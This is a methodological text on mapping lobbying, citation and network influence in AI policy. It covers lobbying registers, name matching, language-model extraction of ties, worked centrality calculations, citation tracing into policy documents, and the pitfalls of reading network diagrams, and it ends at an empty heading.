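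For intergovernmental texts, the EU log is useful mainly when the Commission negotiates for the EU. The Commission did so on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but the wider reporting rule took effect only after the negotiators had finished.

Lobbying registers do not cover job moves or money for election campaigns, so these have to be traced through other records. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, give the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator. His consulting firm now represents a data centre trade group in the rule-making of a regional electricity market, and that work does not appear in lobbying data. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave to campaign groups before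 the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups do not disclose their donors.

### How much lobbying on AI the registers show

American lobbying reports make AI lobbying hard to isolate. Organisations must report which lobbyists they used, what they lobbied on and what they paid. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines a report in which Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 for the last quarter of 2024. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance. The report does not show how much of the money went on AI or which members of Congress or staff the three lobbyists spoke to. Keyword searches don't solve the problem. Hillier found that "safety" could mean protecting children online or preventing misaligned AI, and that most older filings on federal preemption of state law were about banks.

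Every US total for AI lobbying therefore depends on a search rule. Tanglis and O'Grady count any disclosure that mentions AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms. By that rule, 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI for 1,024 clients in 2025. The rule misses filings with vaguer wording, such as "energy infrastructure". It also counts a lobbyist who spent most of the year on taxes and mentioned AI once.

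Because many lobbyists work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client in the same study, and find 6,110. Growth since 2022 depends heavily on which unit is counted, with lobbyists up 168% and pairings up 265%. Mapping a network requires the pairings, which already form an affiliation network with lobbyists on one side and clients on the other. Companies and their trade groups account for 82% of the pairings.

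*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, uses a much narrower rule. It covers eight companies and counts a bill as AI-related only if its title mentions AI, algorithms or deepfakes. In 2024, 84 of the 401 bills that the companies lobbied on met this rule. The 401 is the sum of the eight companies' separate counts, so a bill that both Google and Microsoft lobbied on would count twice. Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, has no AI-related bills in this count because it lobbied on defence and foreign policy bills whose titles do not mention AI.

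Lobbying totals also vary with what they count. The record of almost $130 million for 2025 is what Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The more recent figures cover company spending on all subjects. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

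By Dinesh's count, every bill that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on in 2024 mentioned AI in its title, so their total lobbying spending is a fair stand-in for their spending on AI. Only 11 of the 43 bills that Meta lobbied on mentioned AI in their titles, so a map that sized nodes by total spending would exaggerate Meta's effort on AI compared with OpenAI's.

The EU has no comparable figure for AI because each company on the Transparency Register declares one lobbying budget for everything it does in Brussels. The best-known total, €151 million a year in October 2025, is for the whole tech industry. Kroet (2025) credits it to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and TechCentral.ie (2025) adds that it covers 733 registered groups. In June 2026, the same campaigners published a figure of €73 million, but this covers only the 23 biggest tech spenders, each with a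 declared budget of at least €1 million, so it does not mean that spending had halved.

Meeting counts suggest that AI has a large share of this activity. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which summarises the two groups' findings, reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025. The *Financial Times* later compared the register with the meeting logs. Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026) reports the results. Google and its subsidiaries have had 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. Those meetings were about all subjects, so they must be sorted by topic before they can serve as ties on an AI map.

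The EU lobbying budgets are rough. Companies declare them in bands, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band. After the two campaign groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff made changes worth €47.7 million. About 95% of that sum came from reducing or removing entries that were too high, although LobbyControl emphasises under-reporting. Under-reporting is probably still the bigger problem for a map of the main players, because the under-reporters included large companies such as Nestlé, while the implausibly high entries LobbyControl has since found mostly belong to organisations that few people in Brussels have heard of.

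The register also can't be used to compare the lobbying budgets of companies and advocacy groups. Since 2021, advocacy groups and other non-commercial organisations have declared their total budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget. Comparing Meta's lobbying budget with an advocacy group's total budget would make the group seem to have far more money for lobbying than it does.

### Matching the names

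Turning a list into a network requires recording each actor under a single name. Kergueno's employer appears in MEPs' logs as "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe". Only slightly more than half of MEPs use the official name from the register, so software often cannot connect a meeting to the organisation's budget or category.

A safe procedure keeps the original name in one column and the standard name in another, so that anyone can undo a mistake. Where the record includes a register number, the mapmaker should match on that. Otherwise, fuzzy matching can help by scoring how similar two names are and flagging pairs above a chosen threshold for a person to check. Human review is needed because "TI Europe" looks nothing like the group's official name, while "Council of Europe" and "European Council" look alike but are different bodies.

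The network also needs a rule for when to merge subsidiaries with their parent companies. Tanglis and O'Grady merge the self-driving car company Waymo into Google, and the software company Red Hat into IBM. Merging makes sense for a question about corporate money, but it is less suitable for an expert group, where a researcher from Google DeepMind and a lobbyist from Google may be there for different reasons. The rule should also specify the dates each merger applies to, since companies change owners.

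### Extracting ties with a language model

Many relations appear only in running text, such as press releases and news articles. People used to read these one by one, but a language model can now be used to extract the relations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent example. It maps who supplies chips, data, models and money to whom, but the method would also work for forums.

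The process starts with 36 companies and research groups that build large AI models. For each one, software searches Google month by month from November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "agreement". It then downloads the pages it can open, and a language model goes through each page twice, independently. For every relation it finds, the model must return:

- the two actors, named as in the source;
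- a one-sentence description and the supporting evidence;
- a label for how directly the text supports the relation: explicit, strongly implied or implied;
- a type, such as investment or partnership, a direction and a status, such as proposed or established.

This is close to the spreadsheet row a careful researcher would fill in by hand. Keeping the source's own names is a good choice because name variants can be merged later, in a step others can redo. The raw data had 15,406 different names. Cen and colleagues merged variants, for example by counting DeepMind and Alphabet as Google, and removed people, doubtful relations and any actor with fewer than three entries. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties.

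The team compared 50 randomly chosen relations with their sources. In 45, all five fields they checked were correct. Four could not be checked, for example because the source was no longer available, and one had the wrong status, "proposed" instead of "established". One error in 46 checkable relations is about 2%, which is very good, but the sample is small. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 46 would still contain at most one error about one time in twenty.

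The five fields were the article title, the two names, the type and the status. They did not include the direction of the relation, which matters more to a map of influence than almost anything else. The check also started from relations the model had found, so it could not show how many the model had missed.

The sources are biased. About 80% of the ties, counted month by month, rest on a single document. Press releases leave out disputes, and a status label holds only for the day the article was published. The label "influence" is as unhelpful here as on a hand-drawn map, and Cen and colleagues leave it out of their main ranking of actors.

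Anyone adapting the method to intergovernmental forums would also have to start the searches from the forums and their observer lists, and include the languages of the governments involved. The method's 36 starting points are nearly all companies, its searches are in English, and its search terms are mostly about business deals, so an advocacy group that spent two years working on the Council of Europe treaty might never appear.

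### A worked example with five actors

Suppose companies A and B sit in an expert group with research institute C. A and B also attend a summit, as does trade association E, and C also sits on a scientific panel with advocacy group D. The affiliation matrix M has a row for each actor and a column each for the expert group, the summit and the panel, with a 1 where the actor took part.

| M | Expert group | Summit | Panel |
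|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Projection converts the table M into ties between actors. It multiplies M by its transpose, Mᵀ, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped. For each pair of actors, this multiplies their numbers in each column of M and adds up the results. For A and B it gives 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2, the number of groups they share. For A and D it gives 1×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 0.

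| MMᵀ | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal only counts the groups each actor belongs to, so it can be ignored. The rest of the table shows six tied pairs. A and B share two groups, and A–C, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D share one each.

An actor's degree is the number of other actors it has a tie with:

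degree(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, for all j other than i

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share at least one group and 0 otherwise. A, B and C each have a degree of 3, E has 2 and D has 1.

Betweenness counts how often an actor lies on the shortest paths between other actors:

betweenness(i) = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ, over all pairs s and t that do not include i

In this formula, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. If two routes are equally short, the actors on each route get half a point. Pairs with a direct tie have nobody in between, which leaves four pairs to work through.

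| Pair | Shortest paths | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | A–C–D | C gets 1 |
| B and D | B–C–D | C gets 1 |
| C and E | C–A–E and C–B–E | A and B get ½ each |
| D and E | D–C–A–E and D–C–B–E | C gets 1, A and B get ½ each |

The institute C scores 3, the two companies score 1 each, and D and E score 0. C has no more ties than the companies do, but it is the only route to the advocacy group. The score doesn't show whether C ever carried a message along that route.

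Researchers often divide betweenness by the highest possible score, which for five actors is 6, so C's score becomes 0.5. In real data from the supply-chain network, degree and betweenness sometimes rank companies differently. Snowflake, a data storage company, has fewer ties (481) than Amazon (522) or Meta (488), but its betweenness is higher (0.050, against 0.040 and 0.029). Google comes first on both measures. However, the fifteen actors with the most ties were all among the 36 names the search started from, and the software was used to search specifically for those actors' relations. Cen and colleagues warn that this skews their rankings.

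In the five-actor example, a naming error can change which actor appears most central. Suppose the expert group's list gives company A's full legal name and the summit list gives its brand name. If nobody merges the two entries, the network has six actors, and B becomes the only link between the others at the summit and everyone else. B, an ordinary company, then appears most central because its betweenness jumps from 1 to 6, while C's rises only to 4.

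### Why large groups take over

A projection ties every member of a group to every other member, so a group of n members creates n(n−1)/2 ties. A group of 10 creates 45 ties, while a group of 40 creates 780, more than 17 times as many.

If the invented summit had 40 participants (A, B, E and 37 others who belong to nothing else), the trade association's degree would rise from 2 to 39, and company A's from 3 to 40. The ranking by degree would then mostly reflect who attended the summit. Institute C would still have a degree of 3, although it sits on both of the small bodies where members might work together.

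The usual correction gives each shared group a weight of 1/(n−1), so that the tie between two actors becomes:

wᵢⱼ = Σ 1/(n₉ − 1), over every group g that i and j share

Here n_g is the number of members in group g. The physicist Mark Newman introduced this weighting for networks of scientists who coauthor papers. It is based on each member dividing its attention equally among the n_g − 1 others. In the original example, the expert group and the summit have three members each, so each counts for ½, while the two-member panel counts for 1. The tie between A and B is therefore ½ + ½ = 1. The tie between C and D is also 1, because they are the panel's only members. The other four ties are ½ each.

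With these weights, an actor's ties add up to the number of groups it belongs to, which is 2 for A, B and C, and 1 for D and E. These totals stay the same if the summit grows to 40 participants. A larger group still has more weight overall, but only in proportion to its size. The ties in a group of n members add up to n/2, which is 5 for ten members and 20 for forty.

The assumption of equal attention is crude because it gives a three-person panel that met once stronger ties than a forty-member committee that met every month for two years. If the minutes show how often each body met, the mapmaker can multiply each tie's strength by the number of meetings, or count only the meetings that both actors attended.

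Many programs treat weights as distances when calculating betweenness, so a stronger tie counts as a longer path. In the five-actor example, this mistake would make the routes from A to B through C and through E as short as the direct tie, and E would wrongly gain a third of a point. Using 1/w as the distance avoids the problem and gives the same scores as before.

Weighting cannot make a very large event informative about relationships. The 2023 Hague summit on military AI had 2,000 or more delegates, so projecting its guest list would create about two million ties, most of them between people who probably never spoke to each other. Such an event is better left out of the projection, with attendance recorded as an attribute of each actor.

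## Tracing research citations into policy documents

Membership lists and meeting logs record contact with officials, but research can also reach officials who read it without ever meeting the people who wrote it. Citation tracing follows this second route by linking a policy document to the papers it cites, the papers to their authors, and the authors to their employers. One advantage is that the evidence comes from the people who wrote the document. Companies and advocacy groups may exaggerate their own importance, but they don't usually write an international organisation's reference lists.

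### From a document to an employer

Many studies start from Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that opened in 2019. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, counted about 17.5 million documents in it. The company describes its method in Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, and a trace built on it runs like this:

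1. Software cuts each document into paragraphs and scores each paragraph for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names or "et al."
2. If the score is high enough, the software picks out the title, year and source.
3. It searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and accepts a result that is similar enough to the original paragraph.
4. The researcher looks up the paper's identifier in a database such as Scopus, which lists authors and their institutions.

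Overton prioritizes avoiding false matches over finding every reference, so it aims for at least 98% of its matches to be correct but to find only 80% of references. It does better than that on English documents that cite journal articles, and worse on papers in other languages.

The third step is a particular problem for AI. Overton cannot match a paper that is missing from Crossref unless it holds the paper separately as a policy document. AI researchers often first release their work on the server arXiv as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The server registers its identifiers with DataCite, not Crossref, as it did for the preprint by Murat and colleagues. If a journal later publishes the paper, a title search may still find it, but the trace will probably miss a paper that stays a preprint.

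Most policy documents contain no scholarly references to trace. Murat and colleagues found a scholarly reference in 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and in 4.7% of those from governments. Documents about law and politics cite little research and are more likely to cite other policy documents. Treaties and summit declarations usually have no reference list. Citation tracing therefore works best on the reports and background papers that come before a decision. Showing that those papers affected the text governments adopted requires separate evidence.

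The index records where it collected a document, not necessarily who wrote it. A consultant's report and a recommendation adopted by every member government could therefore both appear under the same organisation's name, which makes the difference between them easy to overlook. Anyone counting citations should separate the two first.

The last link, to an employer, also has a gap, because a professor whose work a technology company funds will appear under the university's name. This matters because the papers that attract the most attention may have a funder that the trace misses, as the title of a 2025 study suggests (*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*). To track academic capture, the mapmaker has to add funding data from the papers' acknowledgements or from grant records.

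### Which scientists intergovernmental organisations cite

In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) applied the method to intergovernmental organisations of all kinds, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank. They started with 305,635 papers cited in these organisations' documents. Matching the papers to Scopus removed about a quarter, leaving 230,737 published from 2015 to 2023.

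Intergovernmental documents directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015. A chain of citations connects 93.3% of papers to policy, but the chain can run in either direction. A paper counts as connected if it merely cites something that a policy document also cites, even if the paper appeared years after the document. The 93.3% figure therefore mostly reflects how densely scientists cite each other.

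A low rate of direct citation is normal, and the rate varies greatly by field. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) checked 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 against Overton, counting documents from governments and think tanks as well. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a project on using language models to write policy briefs, reports the results of that study. Policy documents cited 12.34% of papers in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. The rate was also higher for papers from 2010 (6.47%) than for those from 2019 (0.78%), because officials had had less time to find the newer ones. For the same reason, a trace run today would make last year's AI research look unimportant.

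Papers are more likely to be cited in policy documents if their authors' earlier work has been. Asatani and colleagues found that a paper's chance of a policy citation rose above 10% if one of its authors already had eight or more papers with such citations. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. It also accounts for part of the difference between countries. China had 37% as many policy-cited papers as its total output would predict, but 84% after the team adjusted for journals, references and the authors' records.

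The study's main concept is the "policy-influential scientist". Each paper that a policy document cites is worth one point, split equally among its authors. The team ranks the authors in a field by their total points and counts those at the top as policy-influential, going down the list until the group accounts for 30% of the field's points.

Suppose a small field has ten cited papers. P wrote two of them alone and has 2 points. Q wrote two, each with a different co-author, and has 1 point. Each of the other six papers has three authors who wrote nothing else. P and Q together hold 3 of the 10 points, so they are the policy-influential scientists. They are 2 of the field's 22 authors, or 9%.

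Every field has such a group by definition, so only its small size is interesting. The score counts papers rather than citations, so a paper cited in fifty reports adds no more to the score than one cited in a single footnote. "Frequently cited scientists" would be a more accurate name for the group, since the method doesn't measure influence.

In climate modelling, the group consists of 258 people, or 0.62% of the authors with a policy citation. In the field that the team labels data science and AI, the group makes up 3.5% of such authors. The 300 highest-scoring climate modellers form one tight co-authorship cluster. The top 300 in data science and AI have no clear core, but they still write together more often than chance would predict, as the top authors do in all 23 fields.

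The study does not rule out that a small circle of scientists dominates intergovernmental work on AI, because its AI field mixes very different subjects. Software grouped the papers by who cites whom, and a language model named the groups. The 4,620 papers in the AI group have "digital", "public", "smart" and "platform" among their typical words, and several of the top authors study digital government or online labour. Researchers who work on such different subjects would have little reason to write papers together, so a small circle of experts on the risks of advanced AI could exist without showing up.

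The counting method may also explain some of the gap in percentages. Climate papers often have long author lists, and someone who appears once on such a list gets a small fraction of a point but counts as a whole person in the total, which makes the top group look smaller as a share. The papers also end in 2023, the year of the first AI summit, so the study covers little of the period in which the forums did most of their work on advanced AI.

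The data on employers are more informative. The top ten institutions in the data science and AI group are all universities, with Oxford first. In tobacco control, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris are both in the top ten, so the method can detect an industry that publishes research. This is some evidence that company papers did not dominate what these organisations cited on AI and digital policy before 2024, though the missing preprints and invisible funding weaken it. Citations also don't necessarily indicate agreement, since a health agency may well cite a cigarette maker's study to dispute it.

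Some of the cited research also comes from the organisations themselves. Across all fields, the World Bank ranks sixth among institutions by number of papers cited, and the World Health Organization ranks eighth. When a World Bank report cites a World Bank economist, the citation does not show outside experts influencing the organisation.

### The matched comparison in climate modelling

Asatani and colleagues tested whether the top scientists simply study the subjects that officials care about. They focused on climate modelling, where the top group is easiest to see. For climate papers with at least one policy-influential author, they used software to search 20 million other papers for similar abstracts. The two papers in each pair had to score above 0.8 for similarity, appear within a year of each other and share no authors. The second paper also had to have no policy-influential authors.

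This gave 2,450 pairs. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the papers by the top group (1,228) and 28.1% of the matching papers (688). The paper suggests that the difference may come from close relationships between these scientists and policymakers. It later goes further and concludes that professional stature amplifies the uptake of the work.

The more cautious wording is better. Two papers with nearly the same abstract can differ in the quality of their data, the care of their analysis, the usefulness of their results or their visibility. The journal matters too. In the study, intergovernmental documents cited 24% of the papers in *Environmental Research Letters*, compared with 0.71% of papers overall, but the matching did not take the journal into account. An official may therefore cite one paper rather than a similar one because it appeared in a better-known journal, without having heard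 of either author.

A deeper problem is that the team chose the top group because policy documents cited many of its members' papers, then tested whether policy documents cite more of their papers. If a thousand people each toss ten coins, the fifty with the most heads will average more heads than the rest, even though none of them has any skill at tossing coins. A fairer test would be to choose the group using citations up to, say, 2019 and compare only papers published afterwards. The team also treated the pairs as independent, although some papers appear in several, so the sample contains less information than 2,450 separate pairs would.

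The link to policymakers is real but hard to interpret. Of the 258 scientists, 97 had helped write reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The study also counts citations by the IPCC, so some of these scientists helped write documents that may cite their own papers, and the team does not describe removing such citations. Helping to write a report is certainly a way to influence it, but it is different from being trusted by officials, and a map of influence should show it as participation in the panel's work.

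This study did not include the matched comparison for AI. The 50.1% and 28.1% figures are for climate modelling, which has a long-established assessment body and a close-knit group of authors. There is no good reason to expect the same gap among AI researchers.

### What commenters cite to American regulators

A trace can also start with the evidence that outsiders submit to officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* for the United States, where federal agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information and generally have to consider the comments they receive. The study covers 40 dockets (a docket is an agency's public file on one proposal or request), all related to AI and all followed by some kind of government response.

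The agencies received 13,698 comments. The team dropped mass mailings, extra attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations. In a test on 101 hand-annotated comments, it found between 81% and 90% of the citation passages, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

The comparison with businesses adjusts for comment length, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of the same length.

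| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | No clear difference |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | No clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | No clear difference | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

A business comment of typical length has about four citations, and a university comment of that length has nearly ten. Businesses mostly cite websites.

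Tran and colleagues compare these results with legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture," which holds that well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical information they submit. They find little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way on AI, because businesses cite less evidence than most other commenters.

The finding counts against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with studies. It counts less against Wagner's version, because she is concerned with volume, and adjusting for length takes much of the volume out of the comparison. Businesses filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group. If their comments are also longer, an agency could receive more material from them in total, even with fewer footnotes per page.

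Citations are a poor measure of technical information. An AI company's most valuable knowledge is how its own models behave, and it can describe an internal test without citing anything. A university researcher without access to the model has to rely on published work and will cite more of it. The lower count for businesses is therefore equally consistent with companies having nothing to say and with their knowing more than the literature does. Companies can also leave formal evidence to their trade associations, which cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. The study interprets this difference as a division of labour.

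Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited their own work at least once. The top 5%, or 38 organisations, made 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Businesses did not stand out, although the team had expected them to, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health consultations. The discussion section says that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in the paper's table 15.6% of the works businesses cite are their own, compared with 40.3% for universities.

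When mapping influence, the 38 organisations are worth checking one by one. If a forum's staff report relies on five papers from the same institute, it has one source on that point rather than five. However, raw counts favour organisations that comment on many dockets, so a high count may reflect persistence as much as a narrow range of reading.

Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). After adjustment, no type of commenter relied on them clearly more than another. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review. Tran and colleagues could count the preprints because they searched arXiv and several other databases as well as Crossref. Searching Crossref alone would have missed many of the other 520, which suggests how much AI research may be missing from studies built on Overton.

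When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 self-citations, and the study presents it as a lead for further work. A company decides what to release as a preprint and when, and an official reading its comment may have no outside review to consult. Preprints can still be excellent, and in AI they are often the only version available when a regulator asks for comments.

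The paper also compares its 41.9% with a rise in preprint citations, to 40% in 2024, in what it calls "AI policy documents". But a closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), measured how many academic papers matching the keywords "AI" and "policy" cite at least one preprint. If the 40% comes from the same kind of data, it describes what scholars cite and is no evidence about what governments read.

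The political scientist Roger Pielke uses "honest brokers", the term in the title, for experts who widen the range of options open to policymakers. Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because these groups cite many kinds of sources. But the data do not include what any comment argued for, and a campaign group can cite a statute, three news stories and ten papers that all support the same conclusion.

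The method could be used on intergovernmental consultations, such as the one the Council of Europe held before its treaty talks, but the American results should not be carried over to them. American agencies know that a court may examine how they handled comments, which gives commenters a reason to build a documented case. Few international consultations give commenters that reason.

### What a reference list leaves out

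Citations miss influence that happens in conversation, such as when a scientist briefs a delegation over lunch or a company engineer corrects a definition over the phone. Officials may also use a paper without mentioning it, which Murat and colleagues suggest may explain why so few government documents cite research. *How many scientific papers are mentioned in policy-related documents?* (2016) gave the same warning about an older database. A company with no citations in an OECD report may therefore have influenced it a great deal or not at all.

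The opposite error is to treat every citation as a sign of influence. An author can settle on a recommendation and then look for a respectable paper to support it. Tran and colleagues describe research by Furnas and others on American congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both the Republican and Democratic sides. Each side may have learned from different studies, but it is at least as likely that each chose the studies that suited it. Agencies also often cite comments they reject.

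The sentence around a citation helps show how much the paper contributed to the document. A paper that supplied a definition, a threshold or a list of risks contributed more than one of nine papers cited in a footnote after "AI is developing rapidly". If a recommendation was already in a draft before the citation appeared, the paper probably did not prompt it.

Uncredited borrowing is the hardest to detect by tracing citations, and it may matter most for the texts that governments adopt. The companies' promises to the White House, which fed into the G7 texts, are not scholarly papers, so a Crossref search would not find them. To find such borrowing, a researcher has to compare the wording of the dated texts.

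## Judging what a network diagram can and cannot show

A network diagram combines seats, meetings, grants and job moves in one picture, which tends to look more certain than the records behind it. Network researchers have studied the common misreadings of these diagrams for decades, sometimes in experiments. The same misreadings appear in published accusations about AI policy, including one against technology companies and one against the philanthropists who fund AI safety work.

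### When a group is missing

In the five-actor example, research institute C had the highest betweenness, 3 points, because of the scientific panel it shared with advocacy group D. Suppose the mapmaker left out the panel because it never published its member list. C's betweenness would fall to 0 and companies A and B would become the most central actors, although the actual relationships would be the same.

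A deletion test repeats this for every group in the data. The table shows each actor's betweenness when one group is missing.

| Group left out | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C keeps its lead only if the data include both the expert group and the panel. Anyone who calls C the key broker should say that the claim depends on those two member lists. The test takes a few lines of code on real data, and it can drop actors as well as groups. Without company A, for example, B and C tie at 2 points each.

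The sociologists Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky set out the underlying problem, known as boundary specification, in 1983. The actors themselves recognise some boundaries, such as membership of a committee, while others exist only because a researcher drew them, such as "organisations that work on AI risk". *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) gives an example of what a boundary can hide. Two employees with no link inside their university department may both work with somebody in another department, so a map of the department alone makes them look further apart than they are. Similarly, a map of an AI forum could miss that two delegations rely on the same outside lawyer. Researchers can partly remedy this by asking the actors on a draft map whom they dealt with outside it and adding those names.

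How much missing data matters depends on why it is missing. Kossinets, in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, warns that leaving out actors can change a network's statistics significantly. But when Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) added and deleted nodes and ties at random in simulated networks, centrality scores lost accuracy smoothly and predictably. That reassuring result doesn't cover AI policy records, because their gaps are not random. Meetings in national capitals are missing because they are private, and large companies probably hold more of them than research institutes do.

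### One line for a meeting, a grant and a job

Even a complete map can be misleading if it draws every kind of relation the same way. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes ties that would look striking in a diagram. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, then went to work in the White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump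 administration to keep those restrictions.

The individual links don't support the idea of a channel from Anthropic to the White House, although drawing them with identical lines makes it look as if there is one. An investment gives the investor an interest in the company, but it does not obviously let the company direct the investor. The grants to CSET also began about two years before the Anthropic investment. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he worked in government, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The links do give a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, because the main donor to a think tank had a stake in a company that later supported a policy on which the think tank's former staff had worked.

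The remedy is to keep each kind of tie in its own layer, with dates, and to test every path of more than one tie. The mapmaker should write a sentence saying what is supposed to have passed along the path, such as money, instructions, a draft or a job offer. If the sentence sounds absurd, the path should not count towards anyone's betweenness.

### Central actors without power

Centrality scores can also lead readers to assume that the actor in the middle is the powerful one. The sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues tested this assumption in 1983 in experiments where people bargained over points and could trade only with certain partners.

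A row of five traders, each of whom can close one deal per round, illustrates the logic. Trader 3, in the middle, has a betweenness of 4, traders 2 and 4 have 3 each, and the two at the ends have 0. Yet traders 2 and 4 are in the best position. Trader 1 can deal only with trader 2, so trader 2 can demand most of the points, and trader 3 has to accept terms almost as bad as trader 1's to win trader 2 away. In the experiments, which used a network of this general kind, the people next to the centre did better than the person at the centre.

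This depends on the limit of one deal per round. When talking to one partner doesn't rule out talking to another, as with passing on news, the middle may well be the best position. The mapmaker therefore has to know what the actors are exchanging before using a score to judge their power.

Formal rules can also separate the two. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards that a committee called JTC 21 is writing. The committee belongs to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, but it raises the same mapping problems as an intergovernmental forum and is unusually well documented. According to the European Commission, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups, so it would score highly in a network of shared groups. But ANEC has no vote. *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of the committee, explains that the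 voting rights belong to the national delegations. A map of the committee should show next to each name whether the actor can vote, chair a group or edit a draft.

### Similar actors and influenced actors

Connected actors often behave alike. One may have influenced the other, or they may have made contact because they were already alike, which sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that data on who is tied to whom and what they do generally cannot separate the two explanations without strong extra assumptions.

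A network diagram can make experts look influential even when they have no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 legislators' offices can host an outside expert, and the experts don't influence any of them. Forty offices already favour controls on chip exports, and 30 of those host an expert. Only 10 of the other 60 do. Later, 80% of the offices that already favoured controls back a bill to tighten them, as do 20% of the rest. The bill therefore has the support of 65% of the offices that hosted an expert and 30% of those that didn't, because offices that already favoured controls were more likely to host one.

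| | Offices | Back the bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host an expert | 40 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 65% |
| No expert | 60 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 30% |

The offices with experts are more than twice as likely to back the bill, even though the experts did not influence them. Knowing the order of events doesn't reveal whether there was influence, because an office's existing views may affect whom it hosts first and which bill it backs later. Shalizi and Thomas show with simple examples that asymmetries in one-sided ties cannot identify a causal effect either. Some researchers had hoped they could, on the theory that influence should run more strongly in one direction than the other.

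Shared surroundings cause a similar problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes them and homophily as two nearly ubiquitous confounders in social networks. Two governments in the same expert group may both tighten their rules because they read the same news about a new AI model.

Researchers can rarely control for every relevant trait, because doing so takes very rich data and considerable control over how they collect it. But a map of a single forum has one advantage over a study of thousands of students, because it has few enough actors that someone can look up what each one wanted before the tie began. If a ministry already held the same position two years earlier, the tie is a poor explanation for it.

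### The effect of layout

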